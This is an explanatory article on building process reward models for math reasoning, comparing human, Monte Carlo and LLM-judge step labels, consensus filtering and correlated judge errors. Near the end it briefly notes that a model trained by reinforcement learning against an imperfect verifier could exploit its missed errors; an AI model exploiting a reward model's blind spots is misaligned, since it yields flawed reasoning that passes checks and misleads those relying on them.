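# Using reasoning models' judgments to label training data for process reward models

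## Process reward models and the three sources of their labels

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a written solution for correctness. Most work on PRMs concerns mathematics. A language model writes a solution, usually five to ten steps long, and the PRM gives each step a score between 0 and 1. The older alternative, an outcome reward model, assesses only the final answer, which is a poor guide to the reasoning behind it. For *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), mathematics experts read model-written solutions with correct final answers. They found a wrong step in 3.5% of the solutions to grade-school problems and in 51.8% of those to olympiad-level problems from the Omni-MATH collection.

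The simplest use of a PRM is Best-of-N, in which a language model writes N solutions to one problem and the PRM picks one. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), from the Qwen team at Alibaba that also built ProcessBench, tested this in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They multiplied the step scores within each of eight solutions and kept the solution with the highest product. A PRM can also steer a search, since it can score a step before the rest of the solution exists. *R-PRM* (2025) tests a greedy version, in which the language model repeatedly extends the best-scoring step until the solution is complete. A PRM can also supply the reward when a language model learns by reinforcement, as Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) showed in *ScalePRM* with a 7-billion-parameter model.

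Training a PRM requires many solutions with labeled steps. People labeled the steps at first, but human labeling is slow and expensive, so researchers turned to a statistical substitute, the Monte Carlo estimate, and since 2025 increasingly to other language models, which read a solution and report where it goes wrong. Researchers hope that a verifier that is cheap to run will learn an expensive model's skill at finding errors, but it may also learn to miss the kinds of errors that the expensive model misses.

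### From labels to scores

Zhang and colleagues built their PRMs out of ordinary language models. They removed the layer that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) and put in its place a small head of two linear layers that outputs a single number. They read that number at the last token of each step, so the score pᵢ of step i depends on the problem and on everything written up to that point. The label yᵢ is 1 if the step is correct and 0 if it is incorrect. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which for one solution is

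L = −Σ [ yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ], summed over i = 1, …, t

Only one of the two terms applies to each step. A score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss if the step is correct and 2.30 if it is wrong, so confident mistakes dominate the loss. The upper limit t is the position of the first incorrect step, or of the last step if none is incorrect.

The sum stops at the first error because it is unclear what "correct" means for the steps after it. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a step that computes x = 2 when the right value is 3. Later steps may apply correct algebra to the wrong number, and one could argue for either label. Zheng and colleagues therefore ask only for the earliest error, and Zhang and colleagues delete all later steps from their training data. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of olympiad proofs, follows a stricter convention based on competition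 marking and counts every step that builds on a mistake as wrong.

When labeling stops at the first error, each flawed solution contributes exactly one negative label. A labeler that places the error one step late therefore gives the PRM the real mistake as an example of a correct step, and a possibly correct step as its example of an error.

A discriminative PRM has a scoring head, reads the solution in one pass and generates no text. A generative PRM keeps the language model's ordinary output and gives its verdicts as text, so it can be trained on the usual next-token objective. Rahman and colleagues trained one version that writes only verdicts and another that explains each step before judging it. A generative PRM can also produce a numerical score. For example, *R-PRM* takes the probability of "yes" relative to "no" in the verdict and averages it over several sampled evaluations.

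### One mistake, three labels

A real case from ProcessBench shows how the label sources differ. The problem asks for the integer n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. The answer is 152, because 568 − 360 = 208 and cos 208° = cos(360° − 208°). Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small language model, answered 28 in five steps. The human and judge columns in the table below contain real labels from the annotators and a reasoning model, but the Monte Carlo counts are invented to show what that procedure can do.

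| Step | What the solution does | Human | Completions reaching 152 | Soft label | Hard label | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recalls that cosine repeats every 360° | correct | 8 of 8 | 1.00 | correct | correct |
| 2 | Reduces cos 568° to cos 208° | correct | 7 of 8 | 0.88 | correct | correct |
| 3 | Claims cos θ = cos(180° − θ), so cos 208° = cos(−28°) | **incorrect** | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | correct | **incorrect** |
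| 4 | Rewrites cos(−28°) as cos 28° | none | 0 of 8 | 0.00 | **incorrect** | none |
| 5 | Concludes n = 28 | none | none | none | none | none |

The human label is the easiest to interpret. The identity in step 3 has the wrong sign, and the annotators marked that step as the first error. The best-known collection of such labels for training is PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues published in 2023. Rahman and colleagues count 800,000 step labels in it, on solutions to just 12,000 problems. Its annotators marked each step 1, 0 or −1. Zheng and colleagues treat both 1 and 0 as correct when they train on it, so the labels for this solution would be 1, 1, −1.

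Human annotators also make mistakes. ProcessBench assigned each solution to three experts. On flawed Omni-MATH solutions, all three initially agreed on the location of the first error only 47.8% of the time, even with reference solutions.

Math-Shepherd, a method and dataset from 2024, labels steps without annotators. A language model receives the problem and the solution up to step i, then completes the solution. In Zhang and colleagues' version, it writes eight completions for each step. A program compares their final answers with the known answer. The soft label is the fraction that match, and the PRM learns to predict it using squared error instead of cross-entropy. The hard label is "correct" if at least one completion matches and "incorrect" otherwise.

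If two of the eight completions from step 3 correct the false identity by going back to cos 208° and reach 152, step 3 gets the hard label "correct" despite its error. If no completion recovers from step 4, which carries the error forward in a tidier form, step 4 gets the hard label "incorrect". But the identity in step 4 is true, because cosine is an even function and so cos(−28°) equals cos 28°.

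Both methods work as intended in this example. The completions measure whether a solution can still reach the right answer from this step, while the human label records whether the step itself is correct. Zhang and colleagues make the same distinction between a *value model*, which estimates future success, and a PRM, which should judge the current step. Training on Monte Carlo estimates therefore produces a value model, even though it is called a PRM.

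A stricter threshold for a "correct" label would fix the label on step 3 but mislabel more good steps elsewhere. Suppose the first step is correct on an olympiad problem that the completing model solves once in twenty attempts. All eight completions fail with probability 0.95⁸, so even the lenient rule marks this step incorrect about 66% of the time. The lenient rule also marks a wrong step correct 57% of the time if one completion in ten recovers from it. Both kinds of error depend on how capable the completing model is relative to the problem. The method also needs a known final answer to check against, which most proof problems lack.

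A prompted judge works more like the human annotator. In the ProcessBench prompt, the labeling model receives the problem and the numbered paragraphs of the solution, and returns the number of the earliest paragraph with an error, or −1 if there is none. It needs neither completions nor a reference answer. On the cosine problem, QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open-weight reasoning model, accepted the first two steps, expressed doubt about the third, and tested it with θ = 30°. The two sides came to √3/2 and −√3/2, so it identified step 3 as the error. The label is wrong whenever the model misjudges the solution, so if it had accepted the false identity, the PRM would be trained to accept it too. Zhang and colleagues, who trained PRMs on all three kinds of label, found human labels best for locating errors, judge labels second and Monte Carlo labels worst.

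### How accurate prompted judges are

ProcessBench, the usual benchmark, has 3,400 cases in four levels of difficulty: 400 from GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and 1,000 each from MATH (competition problems), OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open-weight models wrote the solutions. Three experts checked each solution, and if they disagreed, Zheng and colleagues added a fourth and a fifth until three gave the same answer. They discarded the roughly 30% of solutions that never reached this agreement, which probably makes the benchmark somewhat easier than the solutions a model has to label in practice.

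The score is an F1: the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions, where the judge must name the exact step, and accuracy on sound ones, where it must find no error. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model without long reasoning, got 46.3% of the flawed MATH solutions right and 93.1% of the sound ones:

F1 = 2 × 46.3 × 93.1 / (46.3 + 93.1) = 61.8

The arithmetic mean would be 69.7. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower figure, and it falls to zero for a judge that marks everything correct. A model's overall score is the arithmetic mean of its F1 scores on the four subsets.

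In the original tests, GPT-4o scored 61.9, QwQ-32B-Preview 71.5, and o1-mini, OpenAI's small reasoning model of 2024, 87.9. QwQ's score comes from a majority vote over eight readings. With a single deterministic reading, its scores on the four subsets average only 49.1, so much of its higher score came from the voting. o1-mini's lead over GPT-4o in the share of first errors found grew with difficulty, from 19 percentage points on GSM8K to 34 on OlympiadBench.

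GPT-4o and o1-mini differ in more than their reasoning, so comparing one model with its reasoning switched on and off better isolates the effect. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which tests how well models check software agents' steps, reports that reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's step accuracy by 6.1 points. This gain is much smaller than the contrast between GPT-4o and o1-mini might suggest.

ProcessBench no longer separates strong judges well, and *OPV* (Wu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) describes it as saturated. In its tests, DeepSeek-R1-0528, Qwen3-Max-Preview and gpt-oss-120b gave exactly the right verdict in 83% to 85% of cases, using a vote of eight and no reference answers. (These are accuracies and cannot be compared with the F1 scores above.) The same models were right 95% to 96% of the time on the easier question of whether a solution contained any error. When they missed the exact verdict,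 they chose a neighboring step more than a third of the time. Such errors are harmful when each flawed solution supplies one negative label.

Standard F1 scores for 2026 models are hard to find, partly because papers keep reusing old baselines. *GPRM* (November 2026) still lists GPT-4o at 61.9 among its proprietary judges.

Harder benchmarks are more informative. For Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve 80 problems from olympiads held in 2024 or later. They kept 200 solutions, which experts spent over 500 hours annotating. Most of the problems are open-ended, so a judge cannot rely on a remembered answer. When judges had to identify the first error in each solution, the task used in ProcessBench, GPT-5 reached an F1 of 69.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro 52.5 and DeepSeek-R1 45.4. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scored 2.5, compared with a respectable 58.0 on ProcessBench.

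Weak judges err by accepting too many steps. As the models get weaker, their accuracy rises towards 100% on correct steps and falls towards zero on incorrect ones, until they accept nearly everything. Pandit and colleagues also read the output of one mid-strength judge, ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, and found that it repeatedly accepted claims the solution had not justified. In one proof, Gemini 2.5 Pro asserted a general identity after checking it at a single point. The annotators rejected the step, but Seed-OSS-36B accepted it without comment. A PRM trained on such labels would learn to treat confident assertions as proof.

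Newer models have not clearly scored higher. On Hard2Verify's second task, in which the judge labels every step, GPT-5 scored 85.8. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) reran that test in August 2026 with the original prompt, and GPT-5.4 scored 85.3. When they used a longer prompt of their own, GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 73.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 69.5. Opus was usually right when it flagged a step, but it missed more than a third of the wrong ones. The open-weight models missed more, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro catching 52% of the wrong steps and Kimi-K2.6 37%. Open-weight models matter most for labeling because, as Wang and colleagues point out, there are legal and practical limits on using closed models to train others.

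Skill in mathematics also does not guarantee skill in other domains. GPT-5.5 located first errors with an F1 of just 35.2 on the deductive logic problems in *LSR-Ben* (2026).

On all but a few problems, the three models that wrote the Hard2Verify solutions judged a larger share of their own steps correctly than they had written correctly. Pandit and colleagues take this as a sign that checking is easier than solving. If so, a model could usefully label solutions it could not have written. But the share of correct steps is a low baseline, because a judge that approves every step matches it without checking anything.

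### Why train a verifier at all

Calling a good judge every time a solution needs checking is expensive. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 2.9 million tokens to assess the 200 solutions in Hard2Verify once, about 14,500 per solution. Wang and colleagues put the cost at $79, or 40 cents per solution. A discriminative PRM generates no tokens and scores every step in a single pass over the solution.

At forty cents per proof, the cost of judging adds up quickly in training. In the reinforcement learning experiments of Rahman and colleagues, a model writes 16 solutions to each of 17,000 problems, or 272,000 solutions in one pass through the data. Judging them all at the Opus price would cost roughly $108,000. The cost would usually be lower, because olympiad proofs take longer to check than ordinary competition answers and cheaper judges exist. Wang and colleagues ran a panel of three gpt-oss-120b judges,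 plus a consolidating call, for about 3 cents per solution. Even at that price, each pass would cost about $9,000 when training one small model.

Using a reasoning model to judge steps during search is slow as well as expensive. A search that chooses among several candidate steps at every turn must wait until all of them have been judged, and the model may write thousands of tokens for each judgment.

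Most of the computation happens up front, during labeling, when the judge reads each training solution once. The trained PRM can then score any number of new solutions with a single pass each. Generative PRMs save less computation because they also write text, but this gives them some room to reason before the verdict.

Training a PRM on a judge's labels works only if the PRM learns the judge's ability, and on hard material the trained PRMs have done badly. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the larger of the two PRMs that Zhang and colleagues released, scores 78.3 on ProcessBench. On the same task in Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues measured 37.3, about half of GPT-5's score. Poor labels may explain this as much as poor transfer does, since Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the judge in Zhang and colleagues' labeling experiments, scored only 16.4 on that test when prompted directly.

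## Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and agreement between a judge and Monte Carlo estimates

Zhang and colleagues' experiment comes closest to separating the effect of poor labels from the effect of poor transfer. They labeled the same set of solutions in two ways, trained a PRM on each set of labels, and reported how well the labeling model itself checks solutions.

### One set of solutions, two sets of labels

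Qwen2-Math models generated 860,000 solutions to problems with known answers. Qwen2.5-Math models generated the completions for the Monte Carlo labels. For the judge labels, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct assessed the same solutions step by step. One PRM was trained on each set of labels, both starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. A third PRM was trained on 264,000 human-labeled solutions from PRM800K. Those solutions are different and cover only MATH problems, so the strictly controlled comparison is between the first two PRMs.

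| Source of labels | Training solutions | First error found in flawed solutions | Sound solutions passed | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 30.6% | 64.7% | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judge | 860,000 | 31.1% | 96.6% | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Humans (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 41.7% | 89.8% | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| *The judge itself, prompted* | none | 46.1% | 93.4% | 61.2 | 65.5% |

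The two middle percentages are unweighted averages over ProcessBench's four subsets. They show that the PRMs trained on Monte Carlo and judge labels find about the same share of errors. The difference in F1 comes almost entirely from error-free solutions, which the Monte Carlo PRM often rejects. On OlympiadBench, it accepts only 41.3% of them, while the judge-trained PRM accepts 97.1%. One would expect this failure when completions cannot solve a hard problem even from a correct step. On grade-school problems, where completions nearly always succeed, the Monte Carlo PRM is the best of the three, with an F1 of 74.0, compared with 68.2 for the PRM trained on human labels and 60.9 for the one trained on judge labels.

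Monte Carlo labels do not always have this effect. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same base model on the public Math-Shepherd data, the resulting model accepted 95% of sound solutions but found only 19% of first errors.

### Why Best-of-8 reverses the order

The three PRMs rank in the opposite order on best-of-8. Each PRM chose among eight solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and a choice counted as correct if its final answer was correct. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the best and worst PRMs differ by only one percentage point, and all three scored below a majority vote over the eight answers, which scored 66.2%.

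Part of the explanation is that Best-of-8 gives full credit for a correct answer reached by bad reasoning. Annotators working with Zhang and colleagues read solutions with correct answers by the same model and found faulty steps in 5.1% of those on GSM8K, 11.9% on MATH, 27.4% on OlympiadBench and 43.4% on Omni-MATH. A PRM that correctly marks down such solutions loses points on Best-of-8. Monte Carlo labels measure whether the correct answer can still be reached, which is much closer to what Best-of-8 rewards.

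The results also depend on how step scores are combined. The figures in the table come from multiplying the scores of all steps. When Zhang and colleagues used only the last step's score, the Monte Carlo PRM rose to 66.7%, above the majority vote, and the human-label PRM scored 64.7%. When they used the lowest step score, the Monte Carlo PRM fell to 64.1% and the other two tied at 65.6%, so the reversal disappeared. The last step usually contains the final answer, so a PRM that does best when only this step counts is working largely as an outcome reward model.

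Best-of-8 scores are therefore weak evidence of whether a PRM can find errors, and ProcessBench is the better measure of what a PRM has learned from its judge.

### The verifier compared with its judge

The judge scores 61.2 on ProcessBench, and the PRM trained on its labels scores 46.5. On every subset, the PRM finds fewer first errors than the judge and passes more sound solutions. On Omni-MATH, for example, the PRM finds 22.3% of first errors and passes 95.4% of sound solutions, compared with 36.6% and 90.9% for the judge. The error figures also count a flag on the wrong step as a failure, so they don't directly show how often each model accepts flawed solutions. But since the PRM also passes more sound solutions, it probably accepts even more flawed ones than the judge does.

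The training loss may explain this. Suppose the judge flags a certain kind of false step 40% of the time, and nothing in the text reveals which instances it will flag. Cross-entropy is then lowest when the PRM scores all such steps 0.6, the share labeled "correct". If any score above 0.5 counts as acceptance, the PRM accepts all of them, including those the judge flagged. Similarly, the PRM would accept sound steps that the judge only occasionally flags, which would explain why it passes more sound solutions. Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits both columns. It would also mean that a PRM exaggerates its judge's tendency to accept or reject a given kind of step.

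So both explanations for weak PRMs are partly right. The judge missed more than half of the first errors, and the PRM trained on its labels missed a good part of those the judge caught.

### Consensus filtering

PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels reject too many sound solutions to hard problems, and PRMs trained on judge labels accept too many flawed ones. Since the two kinds of label fail in different ways, Zhang and colleagues decided to keep a solution only where they coincide. The procedure for one solution is as follows:

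1. Find the first step whose hard Monte Carlo label is "incorrect". This is the Monte Carlo position of the first error. If there is no such step, the position is "none".
2. Have Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judge the solution without the known answer. It writes an analysis of each paragraph in turn and stops at the first one with an error.
3. Keep the solution if both methods name the same step or both find no error. Otherwise discard all of it.
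4. Train on the hard labels up to the first error.

In the cosine example from the previous section, the judge placed the error at step 3, but the Monte Carlo estimate from the (invented) completions placed it at step 4. The filter would discard this solution even though the judge was right.

The final labels all come from the judge, and the Monte Carlo estimates only determine which of the judge's labels are kept.

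The filter kept about 350,000 of the 860,000 solutions, or 40%. The PRM trained on them scored 46.3 on ProcessBench, practically the same as the 46.5 from training on all the judge's labels. Zhang and colleagues present this as a gain in data efficiency. It may be one, but they don't report a score for a PRM trained on 350,000 judge-labeled solutions chosen at random. If that PRM also scored about 46, the filter would be no better than discarding solutions at random.

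In the second run, Zhang and colleagues produced 3 million Monte Carlo-labeled solutions, and the filter kept 1.5 million. Training on all 3 million gave an F1 of 40.2, almost the same as the earlier 40.1 from less than a third as much unfiltered data. Training on the filtered half gave 66.5. More data evidently helps only once the labels are clean enough. The run shows that filtering beats raw Monte Carlo labels by a wide margin, but again no PRM was trained on judge labels alone at this size, so it is unclear whether, or by how much, filtering beats those.

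The 66.5 also depended on hard labels, since the filtered data gave only 49.3 with soft ones. A soft label can give a correct step a target of, say, 0.4 because most completions later went wrong, which blurs the distinction between good and bad steps that filtering had sharpened. Before filtering, hard and soft labels had tied at 40.2, presumably because the data was too noisy for the choice to matter. Requiring more successful completions before labeling a step correct lowered F1 on the unfiltered data, from 40.2 when one success in eight was enough to 29.5 when all eight had to succeed.

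### How the released verifier outscored its judge

Zhang and colleagues released two PRMs made with this filter. On ProcessBench, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scores 73.5 and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scores 78.3. Both score well above Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct (61.2), the judge that supplied their labels. The 7B model also scores slightly above QwQ-32B-Preview (71.5), but both PRMs score far below o1-mini (87.9).

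The 7B verifier outperforms its judge because it catches more errors. Averaged over the subsets, it finds 62.7% of first errors, compared with the judge's 46.1%, though it accepts fewer error-free solutions (88.8% compared with 93.4%). The PRM trained only on judge labels was more lenient than the judge, so the verifier's advantage at finding errors is unlikely to come from imitating the judge more faithfully.

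The known answers are one source of it. The judge isn't given them, but they determine whether a completion succeeds, and so they affect which of its labels the filter keeps. When the judge misses a mistake that ruins the final answer, the completions usually fail and the filter drops the solution. The PRM is therefore trained on far fewer oversights than the judge makes.

*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a project on cleaning Monte Carlo labels, tried consensus filtering with the much stronger QwQ-32B as judge but only 100,000 training samples. Its PRM scored 52.5, far below the models trained with Qwen's recipe on 1.5 million filtered solutions, which scored 66.5 in the experiment and 73.5 in the released version. The smaller dataset may be part of the reason, although the two projects differ in other ways as well. The amount of data does not explain the seven-point gap between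 the two Qwen models, and neither does the published description.

ProcessBench also favors these verifiers because, as Ding and colleagues point out, its problems and solution-writing models resemble those used for synthetic training data, with MATH among the sources and Qwen and Llama models among the writers. The 72B verifier doesn't have that advantage on the olympiad proofs of Hard2Verify, where it scored 37.3.

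### What agreement buys

A little probability shows when a filter like this should work. Take a label to be the position of the first error, or "none". Let the judge's label be right with probability a and the Monte Carlo label with probability b, and suppose for now that the two fail independently. If both are right, they agree and the solution stays. If only one is right, they differ and it goes. If both are wrong, they agree by accident with some probability c. So

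share kept = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)c

share of kept labels that are right = ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)c)

With a = 0.75, b = 0.5 and c = 0.2, the filter keeps 0.375 + 0.025 = 40% of solutions, and 94% of those have the right label. Raising c to 0.8 increases the share of solutions kept to 47.5% but lowers the share of those with the right label to 79%.

These inputs are illustrative, and other combinations would also give the 40% that Zhang and colleagues kept, but each input is plausible. If half of all solutions were flawed, the judge's ProcessBench results would imply that a is about 0.70. Ding and colleagues compared Monte Carlo labels with the human labels in ProcessBench and found that 52% were wrong when Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote the completions and 56% when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did, so b would be a little under 0.5. A five-step solution has six possible labels, five of them wrong,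 so two wrong labels chosen at random would match one time in five.

The formula is easier to read as odds. The odds that a kept label is right are

a/(1 − a) × b/(1 − b) × 1/c

In this example, the judge alone gives odds of 3 to 1. A Monte Carlo label that is right half the time multiplies those odds by 1, so the whole improvement, to 15 to 1, comes from the last factor, which reflects how rarely wrong labels coincide. However good the judge is, the filter improves on its labels only if c is below b/(1 − b). At b = 0.5, this holds unless c is 1. At b = 0.3, wrong labels must coincide less than 43% of the time, and above that rate the filter makes the labels less accurate.

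The formula also shows that the share of data kept is a poor measure of label quality, because it rises both when the labelers get better and when they make more of the same mistakes. *GenPRM* (2025) used a similar filter with QwQ-32B and discarded about 51% of its data, but that figure is not enough to tell whether its labels were cleaner than Qwen's.

Independence is the weakest assumption, because a confusing solution is likely to defeat both methods. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard identity for the chance that two labelers fail together, given a correlation ρ between their errors:

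P(both wrong) = (1 − a)(1 − b) + ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

Among the model pairs they studied, ρ averaged between 0.26 and 0.42, depending on the method and on whether the two models came from the same family. Putting 0.36 into the example changes it as follows:

| | Kept, independent errors | Right, independent errors | Kept, ρ = 0.36 | Right, ρ = 0.36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.2 | 40% | 94% | 49% | 92% |
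| c = 0.8 | 48% | 79% | 62% | 74% |

If the judge and the Monte Carlo estimates fail on the same solutions, the loss is only a few points. It is much larger if they also fail in the same way, so c is the main concern.

### How often language models share mistakes

Nobody seems to have measured c for first-error labels, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured the same quantity for multiple-choice exam questions, using the answers of hundreds of models on two public leaderboards. On one, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, where random choice would give 33%. On the other, which had more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. In the example above, a c of 60% would leave 83% of kept labels right, and a c of 42% would leave 88%, instead of 94%.

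Kim and colleagues also found that models shared more mistakes when they came from the same company or had the same underlying architecture, with each factor adding about seven percentage points on the second leaderboard. This is relevant to the Qwen pipeline because Zhang and colleagues used Qwen models to write the solutions, complete them and judge them. More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even when their makers and designs differed, so choosing a more accurate judge may not make its mistakes more independent of other models' mistakes.

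Multiple choice exaggerates the problem, however, because there are few wrong answers to choose from. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had four models from different companies solve the same problems and counted how often all four gave the same wrong answer. This happened 14.3% of the time on ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, but only 0.4% of the time on free-form mathematics problems from MATH-500 and 4.0% on those from OlympiadBench. Difficulty does not explain the gap, because the panel's majority answer was right about as often on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems (43%), as on MMLU-Pro (46%), yet the four models never agreed on a wrong AIME answer. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) found a similar pattern among repeated answers from a single model, with agreement more closely related to correctness on AIME, which has a thousand possible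 answers, than on four-option science questions.

First-error labels are more like multiple-choice answers. A solution of five to ten steps has only six to eleven possible labels, and wrong labels are not spread evenly among them. Judges that miss the exact step often choose a neighboring one. Ding and colleagues found that Monte Carlo estimates also usually place the error close to its true position, and tend to place it too late. Two methods that both tend to pick the following step will agree on a wrong label more often than they would by chance.

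However, Monte Carlo estimation checks completions against the known answer, which protects the labels from the kind of common misconception that the exam studies measure. Suppose the judge and the completing model both treat the false identity in the cosine example as true. The judge marks step 3 as correct, but the completions continue from cos(−28°) and reach the wrong answer, so the Monte Carlo label marks the step as an error. Because the two labels disagree, the filter discards the solution.

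Two prompted judges would have no such protection. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families classify how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority answer of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, which made the nine worth about 2.2 independent votes. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. People disagree about some of these items, so the problem may be smaller in mathematics.

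Choosing a second judge from another company, the usual remedy for shared errors, seems to help less than people hope. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of open-weight models assess the same true-or-false claims and found that up to 37% of the claims both models accepted were false. When they read the models' verdicts from internal activations, errors were less correlated in pairs from different families (0.26) than in pairs from the same family (0.36). But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for mixed pairs (8.9%) than for matched ones (9.8%), and mixed pairs did slightly worse under another way of reading the activations. Differences in accuracy between pairs outweighed the benefit of diversity. If this carries over to step labels, a project should prioritize the second judge's accuracy over its difference from the first.

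### Right answers reached by wrong steps

The known answer doesn't help detect a mistake that leaves the final answer correct. A solution may guess a pattern from three cases, skip a case that happens not to matter, or make two errors that cancel. Completions from its later steps will often reach the right answer, so the Monte Carlo label is usually "none". If the judge also misses the mistake, it gives the same wrong label, so c is close to 1 for these solutions.

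The effect could be large on hard problems. Suppose that 43 of 100 solutions with correct final answers to Omni-MATH-level problems are flawed, as in Zhang and colleagues' annotation. If the completions reveal no error in any of the 100, and the judge passes 90% of the sound solutions and half of the flawed ones, the filter would keep about 51 sound and 21 flawed solutions. All of them would be labeled error-free, and nearly 30% of those labels would be wrong. The pass rates are guesses, but the training data does contain some noise of this kind, and the noise is harmful. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) describes a test that replaced a growing share of the sound solutions in a training set with flawed ones labeled as correct. ProcessBench F1 tended to fall as the share grew, though the paper's own training method was fairly robust.

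Against this background the released verifiers do better than one might fear. ProcessBench contains 521 solutions with a right answer and a wrong step. Zhang and colleagues report how often each PRM finds the error, averaged over the four subsets:

| PRM | Errors found behind right answers |
|---|---|
| 7B base trained on Math-Shepherd's Monte Carlo labels | 3.8% |
| 7B base trained on Qwen's own Monte Carlo labels | 22.2% |
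| 7B base trained on judge labels | 26.2% |
| 7B base trained on PRM800K | 38.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 58.1% |

The averages give the seven GSM8K cases as much weight as the 259 from Omni-MATH. When all 521 cases count equally, the 7B verifier finds 56% and the 72B verifier 66%, while the model trained on Math-Shepherd still finds under 4%. No other public PRM in the comparison averaged above 50%.

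Filtering and more data together roughly doubled the score achieved with judge labels alone on the cases where the filter should be weakest. One possible reason is that the same kinds of errors also occur in solutions that reach a wrong answer. In those solutions the completions fail, so the two labels can agree on which step is wrong, and the PRM can learn to recognize the same kind of error in other solutions. Even so, the 7B verifier misses nearly half of the errors in solutions that reach the right answer, or puts them at the wrong step. A language model trained against it with reinforcement learning would have many opportunities to find these errors.

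### Which solutions the filter discards

Consensus filtering removes half or more of the data, and it discards sound solutions more often when the completing model rarely solves the problem. If the model solves a problem once in twenty attempts, the arithmetic in the previous section implies that Monte Carlo estimation will falsely mark the first step as an error in about two-thirds of sound solutions. A competent judge finds no error there, so the labels disagree and the filter discards the solution. If the model solves the problem half the time, only 0.4% of sound solutions are lost this way.

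Ding and colleagues observed the same pattern in ProcessBench. They measured how often each of four completing models solved each problem from scratch, and compared where Monte Carlo estimation placed the first error with where humans placed it. Monte Carlo labels that came too early clustered on problems the model rarely solved. With the more capable Qwen model, labels that came too late clustered on the problems it solved most often, because it could repair a faulty step and still reach the answer.

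Together, these tendencies mean that the filter tends to lose sound solutions to hard problems and flawed solutions to easy ones. Difficulty and error are then more strongly correlated in the remaining data than in the original solutions, and a PRM could lower its loss by treating a problem's apparent difficulty as evidence of an error. The released 7B PRM's results are consistent with this. It passes 96.4% of sound solutions on GSM8K, about the same as its judge, but 83.0% on Omni-MATH, where the judge passes 90.9%. Other explanations are possible, since solutions to harder problems are also harder to check. Comparing the labels for each problem before and after filtering would settle the question, but Zhang and colleagues do not provide this comparison.

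The filter also cannot use proofs, which have no final answer to check, so the Qwen verifiers never trained on the kind of problem that makes up most of Hard2Verify.

### Cleaning Monte Carlo labels without a stronger judge

The Qwen results suggest that Monte Carlo labels are useful mainly as a check on a judge. Ding and colleagues disagree, arguing that the labels can be cleaned using only information from the model that writes the completions, even if that model is very small. For their first dataset, they had Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct write 64 or 128 solutions to each of 7,500 MATH problems, and they used the share with the right answer as the model's "self-confidence" on that problem.

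The method, SCAN, uses this number three times. It takes right-answer solutions to high-confidence problems as error-free without checking their steps. It spends completions only on wrong-answer solutions, and only where confidence is high enough for the completions to mean something. And it adjusts the labels just before the apparent error, since the true error is often a step or two earlier. If c is now the share of successful completions from a step and SC is the self-confidence on the problem, the two steps before the apparent error get the soft label

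min(c / SC, 1)

Earlier steps keep the hard label "correct". Suppose the model solves a problem in 60% of attempts (SC = 0.6), and three of eight completions succeed from the step before the apparent error. The usual rule would give that step a label of 1. SCAN gives it 0.375/0.6 ≈ 0.63, because the model succeeds less often from that step than from the start of the problem. Dividing by SC avoids lowering the step's label for failures that reflect the model's general weakness.

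On ProcessBench, Ding and colleagues found that this cut the share of wrong labels from 52% to 29% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and from 56% to 19% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A 7B PRM trained on the first dataset, of 101,000 samples, scored 56.8, about the same as the 56.5 from human labels. Adding 97,000 samples made with two other models raised the score to 59.1. Both PRMs started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which scores 19.9 as a prompted judge, so they did not learn this ability from a judge. The full dataset took only about 375 GPU-hours to make. The trained PRMs checked 44 solutions a second, while a 7B reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 checked one every two seconds and scored lower (53.4).

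SCAN still has the biases of its source. The better of its two PRMs accepts only 47.8% of correct solutions on OlympiadBench and 53.1% on Omni-MATH, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepts 85.5% and 83.0%. Because SCAN restricts the data to problems the completing model can solve, the PRM learns little about what correct solutions to hard problems look like. Ding and colleagues also concede that their method cannot detect flawed steps in solutions that reach the right answer, which it treats as positive examples without checking them. In a small sample of ProcessBench errors, their PRM caught 15 of 20 calculation errors but only 9 of 20 logical errors and 10 of 20 conceptual ones.

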